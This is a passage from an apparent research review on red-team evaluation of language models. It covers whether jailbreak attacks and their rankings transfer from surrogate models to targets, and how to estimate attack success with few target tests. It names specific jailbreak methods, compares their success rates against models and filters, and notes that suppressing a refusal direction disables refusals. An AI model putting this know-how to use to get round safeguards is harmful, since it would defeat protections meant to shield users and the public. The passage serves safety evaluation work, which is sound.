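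They then tested whether a prompt's strength on one model, the source, predicts its success on another, the target. They counted a prompt as successful if its success score on the target was at least 0.5. The transfer AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails. A value of 0.5 means strength on the source doesn't predict success on the target, and 1 means it separates successes from failures perfectly. They calculated the AUROC in both directions for every pair of models and averaged the two values.

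In this sample, no highly similar pair of models had a low transfer AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. An evaluator could therefore favour a surrogate that resembles the target, though a dissimilar one may also work. Measuring similarity requires access to both models' internals, so evaluators cannot do it for closed targets.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that the relationship strengthens with model size, but only six of their models are that large, which gives 15 pairs to compare. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models, so some of the similar pairs probably also share much of their safety training.

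### Why a high AUROC does not preserve the order of strategies

The transfer AUROC pools all 10,329 prompts, so it compares prompts that differ in both strategy and request. A high value could mean that the same strategies work on both models, or that both models are easy to jailbreak on the same requests.

Suppose that strategies A and B each produce 50 prompts from easy requests and 50 from hard ones, with these invented results:

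| Prompts | Strength on the source | Share that succeed on the target |
|---|---|---|
| A, easy requests | 0.9 | 80% |
| B, easy requests | 0.8 | 90% |
| A, hard requests | 0.2 | 10% |
| B, hard requests | 0.1 | 20% |

Strategy A outperforms strategy B on the source model for both easy and hard requests, but B outperforms A on the target model for both. An evaluator who ranked them on the source would therefore choose the wrong one for the target. Yet the transfer AUROC is about 0.83, because most comparisons between a success and a failure pair an easy request with a hard one.

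The AUROC could also be high without a stable ranking of all the strategies. If ten of the 33 strategies failed almost everywhere, their weakness on the source model would correctly predict that their prompts were likely to fail on another model. This would raise the AUROC even if the order of the strong strategies changed completely.

To compare strategies, an evaluator should calculate the AUROC separately for the prompts made from each request, then average over requests. A more direct method would be to average each strategy's scores over all the requests and compare the two resulting rankings.

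AUROC also does not measure how many prompts transfer. If a target resisted all but 20 of the 10,329 prompts, and those 20 were the strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1. AUROC therefore can't be compared with the 43 percent that Xu and colleagues report for LLM-Adaptive.

### Making two models more alike

Similar models may also share a developer and safety data, so a correlation between similarity and transfer does not show that one causes the other. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly in three pairs of models from different families, by training one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless instructions. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to an increase from 44 to about 59 shared neighbours in every 100.

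Transfer to the imitated model rose in all three pairs, both for prompts in the fixed set and for new ones the researchers built on the source after training. The source had learned nothing from the target's answers to harmful requests, so it could not simply have copied how the target refuses. This is the best evidence so far that similarity itself increases transfer.

The experiment has a possible flaw. Angell and colleagues selected prompts whose strength on the source exceeded a threshold, then measured transfer as the average success of those prompts on the target. Training changes the source, so a different set of prompts may pass the threshold afterwards. If training made the source harder to break, only unusually strong prompts would pass, and these might do better on any target. To check this, someone could train the source to imitate an unrelated third model and see whether transfer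 to the original target rises as much. Transfer also didn't closely track similarity as both increased during training. Angell and colleagues think this may be because they measured similarity at only one layer of the model.

### Shared representations or overfitting

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit weaknesses in representations that models share. If so, a prompt should transfer better the stronger it is on the source model and the more similar the two models are, whether or not it was developed on the source model. If models represent text more similarly as they improve, finished prompts should also transfer more widely, unless developers add safeguards outside the model.

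*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more specific account of what models might share. Earlier work found that refusal in several open models depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Suppressing activity in that direction stops the model refusing, and adding to it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. The 2025 paper reports that the best predictor of a suffix's transfer is how far it pushes activity away from this direction. For some models, how strongly the request activates the direction without a suffix also matters. These two quantities resemble the strength of an attack and the difficulty of a request. If both were similar across models, a suffix that worked on one would usually work on the others.

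Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, argue instead that attacks overfit the source model, exploiting details of its parameters that other models lack. They removed parts of a prompt and measured how much this changed the model's reading of the user's intent. In their example, a GCG suffix accounted for 63 percent of the total effect on Llama 2 7B Chat, the model they built it on, but only 35 percent on Llama 2 13B Chat. The share for text added by PAIR fell from 67 to 43 percent. Because the added text diverted less of its attention, the larger model could recognise the harmful request and refuse.

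Lin and colleagues also swapped the two halves of the GCG suffix, which cut its share on the source model from 63 to 40 percent. They see this as evidence that the suffix depends on a precise arrangement of words fitted to that model. But these figures come from a single request, and rearranging a text could make it less effective even if it exploited a weakness common to all models.

If attacks overfit, a prompt from a long search on one model should lose more of its effectiveness on other models than a prompt written without reference to any model. The image attacks fit this prediction well. An image that defeated eight models but no others must have exploited details of those eight, and a little more training of a targeted model was enough to spoil an image's effect on it. Images may be especially prone to overfitting because a search can adjust thousands of pixels, while a suffix has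 only a few dozen words or word fragments.

Xu and colleagues' results for text do not show the same pattern. Eight of their 13 attacks use feedback from the model they are attacking. These averaged a 49 percent success rate on the four source models, and their finished prompts averaged 23 percent on the three targets. The other five attacks use no feedback, so they cannot overfit, but their average still fell from 41 to 20 percent. Success rates in both groups fell by slightly more than half. LLM-Adaptive, which searches using the source model's word probabilities, produced the most transferable prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to many models' tendency to continue an answer the way it began.

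This comparison is rough because the attacks within each group vary widely. Among the attacks that don't use feedback, PAP kept about three quarters of its success and CipherChat kept an eighth. Among those that do, PAIR kept nearly three quarters and GPTFuzzer less than a sixth. The 13 attacks did not include GCG, for which overfitting seems most plausible. Overfitting may therefore explain why images and some suffixes fail on other models, but it does not explain why text attacks in general lose about half their success.

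## Whether the order of strategies survives a change of model

If the evaluator will rerun strategies on the target, the surrogate only helps to decide which ones to run, so the strategies only need to rank similarly on both models. The evidence so far suggests that a surrogate is usually good enough to pick a strong strategy, though often not the best one. The main exception is a target whose safety training or filter blocks the strategy that works best on the surrogate.

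### Why reweighting cannot correct for a new model

A new model changes each attack's success probabilities, which reweighting leaves unchanged. Suppose that, for every kind of request, attack A succeeds 60 percent of the time on the surrogate and 10 percent on the target, while attack B succeeds 40 percent of the time on the surrogate and 30 percent on the target. Any weights that add up to one still give estimates of 60 and 40 percent, so A ranks first even though B's success rate on the target is 20 points higher. To correct the estimates, the evaluator would have to multiply A's rate by one sixth and B's by three quarters, and can learn those factors only from results on the target.

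The log-odds model of attack strength and request difficulty can include the model m with two more terms:

log(p / (1 − p)) = sₐ − bₓ − rₘ + jₐₘ

Here rₘ is the model's general resistance, which cancels out of the comparison just as request difficulty does, and jₐₘ is the interaction between the attack and the model. In the example, moving to the target lowers A's log-odds by 2.6 and B's by only 0.4. The difference between these drops is the interaction.

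### Models that differ only in their training run

Chang and colleagues' comparison of 150 small models shows how much the order changes between models with almost identical training. They started from 25 sets of pretraining data, which they call data recipes. For each recipe, a public project had already pretrained three 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order in which it reads the data. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, shuffling the examples differently each time. Every resulting model then answered each attack prompt 20 times, and a classifier called WildGuard recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They also ranked the attacks for every model, using the prompts built from the 91 templates.

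The table compares pairs of models by what differs between them. Both correlations include a correction for sampling noise.

| | Only the order of safety examples | New pretraining run, same data | New pretraining run, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across prompts | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Rank correlation across templates | 0.980 | 0.741 | 0.713 |
| Chance that a prompt working at least 90% of the time on one model does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
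| Leads of 10 to 20 points that reverse | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

The most successful template stayed first in 67 percent of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27 percent of pairs from different runs on the same data. Larger leads were more likely to hold, but a lead of more than 20 points still reversed in 8.9 percent of comparisons between runs, compared with 0.05 percent within a run.

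Most of the disagreement appears when only the pretraining run changes, and changing the data as well adds little. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the seed. The data do seem to affect how often a model fails overall. By a rough estimate, the recipe accounted for about half of the variation in the models' average failure rates.

Retraining a model from scratch with the same code, data and seed could still produce a noticeably different ranking of attacks. When the team pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, results from the three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, only a little above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. Tiny differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic grow during training. In a separate check, the weights of two runs with the same seed differed by a few millionths after one step and by about 2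 percent after 100 steps.

### How the best attack can change when most results agree

A correlation of 0.81 still allows large errors on individual prompts. Failure rates in this experiment run from near 0 to near 100 percent, with a standard deviation of about 34 points on the recipe the team studied most closely. Predicting one model's rate on a prompt from the other's therefore gives a typical error of 34 × √(1 − 0.81²), or about 20 points. With a correlation of 0.984, the typical error is about 6 points. The correlation is high mainly because both models refuse some prompts almost always and others almost never.

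The top template is also less likely to keep first place than to stay ahead of any one other template, because it has to stay ahead of all of them. Suppose five templates trail it by 10 to 20 points, and each has the 25.3 percent chance from the table of overtaking it on another pretraining run. If those chances were independent, the top template would stay ahead of all five only 23 percent of the time. If each chance were 2.2 percent, it would stay ahead of them 89 percent of the time.

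Chang and colleagues looked at the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model. A second model, pretrained separately on the same data, failed on these prompts only about 7 percent less often. Most of the strong prompts stayed effective, though their order changed. An evaluator who needs a batch of effective prompts could therefore borrow them from a sibling model with little loss, but one who needs the single best template could not rely on that model's ranking.

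These results may exaggerate how unstable a ranking of strategies is. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so its score depends heavily on how it combined with those few. If the 20-point errors were independent across prompts, averaging over 13 prompts would leave an error of more than 5 points, and averaging over 300 would leave about 1. Some of the error is probably shared across all of a template's prompts, and averaging would not remove it, but a ranking based on hundreds of prompts should still be steadier than this one.

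The use of WildGuard is another weakness. It checked only whether the model refused, so a useless answer counted as a success for the attack. It also missed many refusals, and an audit with human labels lowered the average failure rate from 53 percent to about 28 percent. These mistakes do not explain the effect of the pretraining run, which also appeared when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. But the hand labels do not show which template was best on each model.

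The models are also tiny by current standards. The disagreement between runs was just as clear at 150 and 300 million parameters, but nobody has repeated the experiment on large models. Doing so would take a lot of compute, since pretraining one 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours in earlier work that Chang and colleagues cite. If larger models represent text more similarly, as Angell and colleagues suggest, their attack rankings may also agree more.

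### Family and size

Evaluators often choose a surrogate from the same family as the target, usually a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The published results of He and colleagues for 11 attacks and 200 requests make it possible to check this on larger models. Their success rates give these Spearman rank correlations between models:

| | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
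| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-20b | | | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120b | | | | 0.78 |

The highest correlation is between the two Llama models, which suggests that a smaller model can be a good surrogate for a larger one from the same family. But results for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, correlate about as well with those for either Llama model as with those for the larger gpt-oss model.

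One attack, Rainbow Teaming, causes most of the drop in correlation from 0.87 to 0.52. This search, guided by a helper model, tied for second on Llama 3.1 8B with 96 percent success but came joint last on gpt-oss-120b, with no successes in 20,000 calls. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B has a correlation of 0.84 with the larger Llama and 0.82 with gpt-oss-120b. The attack reached 72.5 percent on gpt-oss-20b, so the search may have broken down on the larger model. Either way, an evaluator who relied on it would have found no jailbreaks on gpt-oss-120b.

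ReNeLLM ranked first on all five models, so choosing the winner on any of them would have given zero regret on the others. Without ReNeLLM, Rainbow Teaming and Best-of-N would have tied for first on Llama 3.1 8B. The best remaining attack on gpt-oss-120b was CodeAttack, at 83.5 percent. An evaluator who broke the Llama tie by picking Best-of-N would have had a regret of 12.5 points on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 83.5 points for Rainbow Teaming.

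On every model, the three template attacks in this comparison had only five or eight tries per request, while the others had up to 100, so the template attacks rank too low. Leaving them out changes Llama 3.1 8B's correlations only slightly, to 0.89 with the larger Llama and 0.48 with gpt-oss-120b.

Attack success rates can be even less similar within a model family than this table suggests. In the results that Xu and colleagues report for 13 attacks on ten models, the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B have a correlation of 0.90 with those for DeepSeek-v3, a model from a different company, but −0.08 with those for Qwen2.5-Max, a larger commercial model from the same family.

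Results from Shukla and colleagues show how much such disagreement matters to someone who only wants a good attack. They let one of their selection algorithms learn a mixture of attacks on one model, then used that mixture on another. With Gemma 3 27B as the target, the mixture learned on the 12B version succeeded on 87 percent of requests, 2 points below the mixture learned on the target itself. Learning on the 4B version gave about 82 percent. Learning on Llama 3.3 70B gave 88 percent, so a large model from another company was as good a surrogate as the Gemma 3 model closest in size to the target.

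The choice of surrogate matters more when few attacks work on the target. An attack called libertas averaged 73 percent across the models that Shukla and colleagues tested but reached only 6 percent on gpt-oss-20b. An algorithm that learned on gpt-oss-20b itself reached 49 percent. Choosing libertas for its high average would have scored 43 points lower than learning on the target, and results on the other models did not identify the attacks that worked on gpt-oss-20b.

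The same team also tried choices learned on Llama 3.1 8B against Grok, a commercial model, and succeeded on 21 percent of requests. Without results for the other attacks on Grok, it is hard to know whether the rate is low because the choices transferred poorly or because nearly all attacks fail on Grok. The rate also varied considerably with Grok's settings and the time of day.

Model size itself has some effect on how closely results agree. Chang and colleagues compared their models with a released version of OLMo 2, a 1-billion-parameter model with similar training. Across prompts, their models' results correlated with OLMo 2's at 0.67 when the models were the same size, 0.44 at 300 million parameters and 0.32 at 150 million. This decline is partly because the smallest models so often failed to refuse that their results varied less from prompt to prompt. A surrogate much weaker than the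 target may answer too many prompts to be informative.

### Safety training

Safety training can change the order of strategies because developers train models against attacks they know about. Attacks known for working well are obvious candidates, so the top-ranked strategies on an old model may be the least likely to keep their rank on a new one.

The reversal between the two Qwen2.5 models fits this explanation. The three most successful attacks on the 7B model were LLM-Adaptive, GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM, with success rates of 82 to 96 percent. On Qwen2.5-Max, all three ranked in the bottom four, and two of them never succeeded. The other ten attacks kept nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

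LLM-Adaptive ranked first or joint first on six of the ten models that Xu and colleagues tested, but succeeded no more than 5 percent of the time on the other four. An evaluator who had chosen it based on its results on one of the six would have had a regret of 64 to 75 points on those four. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to recent advances in safety training. But all four are commercial models, and the attack uses word probabilities to guide its search, which a commercial service may not reveal. Some of the drop may therefore be due to the attack lacking those probabilities.

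In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran 19 attacks on six models with 100 harmful requests and sorted the attacks into five groups. Each group had its own limit on the number of tries per attack, so ranks are comparable only within a group.

Attacks that ask the model to play a fixed persona worked well on older models. The best of them, DevMode, succeeded on 99 percent of requests against Vicuna and 59 percent against Llama 3. It never succeeded on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, while sending the plain requests the same number of times worked on 7 and 5 percent, respectively. Luo and Han think that modern safety training specifically covers fixed personas. An evaluator who used Vicuna as a surrogate for the newer models could have chosen an attack that worked less often than repeating the plain requests.

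Rankings can also reverse between successive models from one developer. The Adaptive attack succeeded on 100 percent of requests against Llama 3 but only 2 percent against Llama 2, while DSN succeeded on 30 percent against Llama 3 and 97 percent against Llama 2. Using one model's best attack on the other would have lowered the success rate by at least 70 points compared with the other model's best attack. These attacks use a surrogate model's internals to build their prompts, so the reversal may partly depend on the choice of surrogate.

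The order of attacks that use a helper model was steadier across models. ReNeLLM led this group on four of the six models and trailed the leader by 3 points on Llama 3 and by 5 on Claude Sonnet 4. With 100 requests, gaps that small could easily be due to chance.

A surrogate with weak safety training may also fail to separate the best attacks. SeqBreak and CodeAttack both succeeded on every request against Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, so those results could not have shown which to choose for Claude Sonnet 4, where SeqBreak succeeded on 60 percent of requests and CodeAttack on 24 percent. On Llama 2, CodeAttack led by 100 to 97 percent, and an evaluator who chose it because of that small lead would have had a regret of 36 points on Claude.

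The models in the examples above differ in more than their safety training. Chang and colleagues isolated the effect of safety training by giving models from the same pretraining runs a different set of public safety data. Across all attack prompts, results before and after the change correlated at 0.558, compared with 0.811 between separate runs with the same safety data.

Almost all of this loss came from prompts in WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, where the correlation was 0.390. On the prompts built from the 91 templates, it was 0.821. The original safety data included examples from WildJailbreak's training set and the replacement did not, which probably explains the difference. New safety training may therefore leave much of a ranking intact but make it unreliable for the kinds of attack that the training covers. The experiment used one replacement dataset and three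 base models for its main comparison, so the effect sizes could differ with other datasets or models.

### Filters and other added safeguards

Xu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B alone and with several added defences, so their results show how much a safeguard can change the order when the model stays the same. Llama Guard is a separate model that screens text, Hidden State Guard looks for signs of an attack in the model's internal activity, and SelfReminder adds safety instructions to the system prompt. Their published reductions imply these success rates for the eight attacks that worked best on the unprotected model:

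| Attack | No added defence | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard | SelfReminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| ActorBreaker | 68.0% | 32.9% | 37.1% | 25.7% |
| ReNeLLM | 66.0% | 48.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| CodeAttack | 57.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| MultiJail | 47.0% | 13.0% | 24.0% | 2.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| PAP | 39.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
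| PAIR | 37.0% | 37.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

Llama Guard stopped LLM-Adaptive completely and had no effect on AutoDAN-Turbo or PAIR. Across all 13 attacks, the rank correlation between the unprotected model and the version with Llama Guard is only about 0.31. An evaluator who chose the attack that ranked first on the unprotected model would have had a regret of 48 points on the protected one, even though both versions have the same weights.

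ActorBreaker, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, ranked second on the undefended model and first under both Hidden State Guard and SelfReminder. Running the top two attacks from the undefended ranking, instead of only the first, would have removed the regret under those two defences and cut it to 15 points under Llama Guard. ActorBreaker may do well because each of its messages looks less like an attack, but a filter that reads whole conversations could remove that advantage.

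Outsiders seldom know which filters a commercial service uses. Luo and Han note that providers may tighten filters for accounts with repeated violations, so a red team's testing could change the system it is measuring. In Luo and Han's pilot runs, success rates on the most advanced commercial models were close to zero, too low to rank the strategies meaningfully. Timm and colleagues had the same difficulty with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

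### Which similarities matter most

Only two of these comparisons change one thing at a time. The defence tests on Llama 3 8B hold the model fixed, and the experiment by Chang and colleagues separates the pretraining run from the data and the safety training. In the other comparisons, model family, size, age and safeguards change together, and the attacks and judges differ between studies. The correlations are therefore only a rough guide to which differences disrupt the order of strategies most.

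Having the same added safeguards seems to matter most for whether a ranking carries over from one model to another. Adding a single filter changed the order more than moving from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B did, and it reduced the top attack's score to zero. Similar safety training seems to matter next most, especially whether it covered the top-ranked attacks. Model family and size are weaker guides. They probably help when models in the same family also share safety training, but the order can be just as similar on a model from another company.

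The best surrogate would be another copy of the target's pretrained model with the same safety training and filters. Developers can build one, but outsiders usually can't. The correlation of 0.984 suggests that even a separate round of safety training on the same data would barely change the order of strategies. Outsiders also can't tell from a version number whether a new release has new filters, new safety training or a new pretraining run.

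## Checking a borrowed ranking with a few tests on the target

An evaluator with permission to test the real system can often collect a few dozen responses per attack, but not thousands. A success rate estimated from fifty tests alone is very noisy. Adding many results from a surrogate model can make the estimate more precise, and if the evaluator combines the two sets of results correctly, the estimate stays unbiased even when the surrogate predicts the target's results poorly.

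### Correcting the surrogate's average

Suppose the evaluator runs one attack against the surrogate on N target requests, where N is large. The evaluator then draws another n target requests at random and runs the attack against both models. Let f be 1 if the attack succeeds on the surrogate and 0 if it fails, and let y be the same for the target. The estimate is the surrogate's average plus the average gap between the models:

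estimated V = (average of f over the N requests) + (average of y − f over the n requests)

The surrogate's true success rate is added once and subtracted once, so on average it cancels and leaves the target's true success rate. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends it to a general method that gives valid confidence intervals whatever machine-learning system supplies the predictions.

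In an invented example, the attack succeeds on 45 percent of 2,000 target requests against the surrogate. On 50 more requests, the two models give these results:

| | Succeeds on target | Fails on target |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on surrogate | 21 | 4 |
| Fails on surrogate | 1 | 24 |

The attack succeeds on 44 percent of the 50 requests against the target and 50 percent against the surrogate, a gap of −6 points. Adding this gap to the surrogate's overall rate of 45 percent gives an estimate of 39 percent for the target. This is lower than the 44 percent from the target tests alone because the surrogate's results suggest that these 50 requests were easier than average.

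The standard error is √(Var(y − f)/n + Var(f)/N). For yes-or-no results, a formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that Var(y − f) is the share of requests on which the models disagree, minus the square of the average gap. Here the models disagree on 5 of the 50 requests, so the standard error is about 4.5 points, compared with 7 points for the target tests alone.

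The method is a simple case of doubly robust estimation in which the evaluator knows the propensities because they picked the tests at random. Random selection is essential because if the evaluator leaves the most dangerous requests out when picking the 50, the correction applies only to the other requests.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predicted values must also not depend on the target results. An evaluator who tried five surrogates and kept whichever best matched the 50 target results would get an interval that is too narrow. Instead of using a surrogate, the evaluator could fit a formula to results on proxy prompts and use it to predict success on each target request.

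### Scaling the surrogate's contribution

A surrogate that predicts the target badly adds noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply its contribution by a factor λ:

estimated V = (average of y over n) + λ · (average of f over N − average of f over n)

Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the surrogate. The best value is

λ = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)]

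which is about 0.8 in the example. The surrogate's success rate was 5 points higher on the 50 requests than on the 2,000, so the tuned estimate subtracts 4 points from 44 and gives 40 percent.

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the two models' results on the same request. If N is very large and both sets of results have variance σ², the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) · (1 + λ² − 2λρ)

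This is smallest when λ equals ρ, where it becomes (σ²/n)(1 − ρ²). Without tuning, it is (σ²/n) · 2(1 − ρ). With a true success rate of 40 percent and 50 target tests, σ² is 0.24 and the standard errors are:

| Correlation | Target tests only | Untuned | Tuned | Target tests needed to match the tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 points | 4.4 points | 4.2 points | 139 |
| 0.3 | 6.9 points | 8.2 points | 6.6 points | 55 |

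The untuned version does worse than ignoring the surrogate at any correlation below 0.5, such as 0.3. The last column is the effective sample size, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses to measure the benefit. A surrogate with a correlation of 0.8 is worth 89 extra target tests, and one with a correlation of 0.3 is worth five.

These figures assume that the evaluator knows the best λ. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate it from the same few target tests, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors in this estimate can outweigh the gain. For normally distributed data, tuning λ helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 tests and 0.24 for 20.

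Estimating λ and the success rate from the same tests can also make the interval too narrow. In an experiment on protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labelled cases, these intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time. Mani and colleagues avoid this by estimating λ on one half of the data, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging. That raises the threshold to 0.21 for 50 tests and 0.35 for 20. Their formula for normally distributed data gives a standard error of about 6.8 points with 50 tests and a correlation of 0.3, which would leave only about half of an already small gain.

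Surrogate results help least on well-defended targets, where evaluators most want help. If an attack succeeds on 5 percent of requests against the target and 50 percent against the surrogate, the correlation between the yes-or-no results cannot exceed 0.23, even if every request that succeeds on the target also succeeds on the surrogate. Combining the surrogate results with 50 target tests would then give at most the precision of 53 target tests alone. Averaging several surrogate responses per request may raise the correlation, because the average separates requests that nearly always succeed from those that succeed only sometimes.

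### Comparing two attacks

To rank attacks A and B, the evaluator needs the difference between their results. The same formulas apply if y is A's result minus B's on the target and f is the same difference on the surrogate. But these differences may be much less correlated than the results for either attack alone. If the two models' results are correlated only because the same requests are hard on both, subtracting one attack's results from the other's removes most of that correlation. The surrogate then helps only as far as its results predict which attack works better on each request.

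Results from several models may predict the target better than results from one. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) estimates a new model's score from a few of its own results and older models' results on the same prompts. The method fills in the new model's missing results from patterns in the older ones, then corrects the average with a version of the difference estimator. Across five benchmarks, this made the confidence interval for one model's score more than 20 percent narrower on average when the model had answered only a small share of the prompts.

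The intervals for differences between two new models were more than 30 percent narrower than those from ordinary averages of separate random samples. The method worked best when both models answered the same prompts, so part of that gain came from pairing. None of the five benchmarks tests safety, and the comparisons were between models, not attacks. Older models picked at random gave more precise estimates than the lowest-scoring ones, which may still help in choosing surrogates.

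### Shortlisting with random checks

Testing 100 attacks on 50 requests each takes 5,000 target responses, even with one try per request. An evaluator limited to 1,000 responses could test the ten attacks that rank highest on the proxies and ten drawn at random from the other 90.

Testing only the proxy's winner would be much riskier, since the best template in the experiment by Chang and colleagues was still the best after a new pretraining run in only 27 percent of pairs. Testing a short list can recover much of the loss. For each of the three defences added to Llama 3 8B in the previous section, the best attack on the defended model was among the top three on the undefended one.

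If the shortlist has missed the best attack, the ten random checks have only an 11 percent chance (10/90) of including it. They are more useful for estimating how many good attacks the proxy ranking placed too low. If one of the ten beats the shortlist's winner, a natural estimate is that about nine of the 90 would. If none does, as many as 22 of the 90 could still be better, at 95 percent confidence. With 30 random checks and the same result, that limit falls to seven. These figures assume that the measured success rates are accurate, so the evaluator should retest any surprise winner on new requests.

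A red team that repeats this on many targets can also estimate how often its shortlists miss the best attack. The miss rate is at least the share of targets on which a random check beats the whole shortlist, since every such case is a miss. It is at most nine times that share, since the checks reveal a miss at least one time in nine. If a check beats the shortlist on one of 20 targets, the shortlists miss the best attack between 5 and 45 percent of the time, before allowing for chance in such a sample. Complete results on older models would give a narrower range, provided the new targets resemble them.

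The analysis must also account for how the evaluator chose the tests. If early results decide which attacks get more tests, a method that assumes a fixed random sample doesn't apply. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for ranking language models when earlier results determine the next comparison.

### How much change an order can withstand

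With no target tests, an evaluator can still ask how different the target would have to be to reverse the ranking. The lead of A over B on the target is

lead on target = lead on surrogate + (change in A − change in B)

If moving from the surrogate to the target changes both attacks' success rates by the same number of points, the gap between them stays the same. Suppose the evaluator believes that, beyond this shared change, no attack's success rate moves by more than δ points. The order then holds on the target if the lead on the surrogate exceeds 2δ points. For example, a 20-point lead can withstand separate changes of just under 10 points each.

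Gaps in percentage points shrink when the target is much harder to break, so odds are a better scale for such targets. If A succeeds on 60 percent of requests and B on 40 percent, A's odds are 1.5 and B's are 0.67, a ratio of 2.25. B overtakes A on the target only if A's odds fall by a factor more than 2.25 times as large as the factor for B.

The calculation is easy, but choosing a believable limit δ is hard. Evaluators can look at how much attacks' success rates have shifted relative to one another between models they have already tested. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, leads of more than 20 points reversed 8.9 percent of the time between pretraining runs on the same data, so a δ of 10 points would have been too small even for models that similar. An unknown filter can cause much larger shifts. Llama Guard cut one attack's success rate by 97 points and did not affect two others, and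 with a limit wide enough to allow for that, evaluators could rule out almost no reversals.

### When to decline to rank

An evaluator who can neither test the target nor justify a limit on the changes should not publish a ranking for it. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study a similar decision for question-answering systems. Their method either guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that a system will answer enough questions with few enough errors, or declines to do so. They prove that if the evaluator knows only an upper limit on the importance weights, no procedure can always tell which systems qualify, however much data it has.

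Liu and colleagues' method can fail to give a guarantee in most settings. In 1,024 simulated settings, it gave a guarantee in 583 when given the exact weights, but in only eight when it had to estimate them. None of these guarantees was false. It also gave no guarantee when they applied it to a real change of dataset, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news.

A jailbreak evaluator can rank some pairs of attacks and leave others unranked. For each pair, the evaluator calculates a confidence interval for the difference in effectiveness on the target and reports a tie if the interval includes zero. Ten attacks make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally effective, an evaluator using separate 95 percent intervals would wrongly declare a leader in about two pairs on average. The evaluator therefore needs wider intervals that account for the number of comparisons.

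Zollo and colleagues use a similar rule to choose system prompts. Their method returns every prompt whose upper bound on risk is acceptable, and it may return none. A red team could likewise keep every attack that might still be the best and run all of them if the budget allows.

### Averages and worst cases

How much a wrong choice matters depends on the purpose of the ranking. A developer comparing two attacks across ordinary misuse attempts needs their average success rates. A safety claim depends on the strongest attack available, and an attack chosen using proxies can't have a higher true success rate than the best attack on the target. The gap between these two rates, the selection regret, is therefore also the amount by which a safety report understates the risk from the attacks on its list.

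Attackers can also switch between attacks, so even the best single attack's success rate understates what they can do. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran nine versions of PAIR on 100 requests against Mistral 7B. The average version succeeded on 40 percent of requests and the best on 69 percent, but for 88 percent of requests at least one of the nine worked. They also ran 36 versions of an attack that encodes the request against Llama 3.1 8B. The average version succeeded on under 3 percent of requests and the best on 17 percent, while all 36 together succeeded on 43 percent.

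Some of that increase comes from having 36 tries at each request, which also give the judge more chances to wrongly count a failure as a success. To show that variety matters, an evaluator should compare the 36 versions with 36 tries of the best version.

A worst-case evaluation may need a different shortlist, because the attacks with the highest averages may all work on the same requests. Suppose that out of 100 requests, attack A succeeds on 60, B succeeds on 55 of those same 60, and C succeeds on 30 of the other 40. C ranks last, but A and C together succeed on 90 requests, while A and B together succeed on only 60.

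The aim also affects which requests to test on the target. A random sample works for estimating an average failure rate, but it may contain few of the requests on which the target is weakest. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines target results with those of a cheaper proxy system to find situations where the target is likely to fail. Averaging the results of tests chosen this way as if they were random would overstate the usual failure rate.

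An attack source that is worse on average can still be the better choice for finding the single strongest prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) considers a red team choosing between a cheap model and a better, more expensive one to write its queries. The cheap model can write 50,000 queries for the price of 5,000 from the better model, and one of them may be stronger than anything in the smaller set. The paper uses samples of 100 to 1,000 queries from each model to forecast which is more likely to produce the strongest query within the budget.

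### Attackers who adapt

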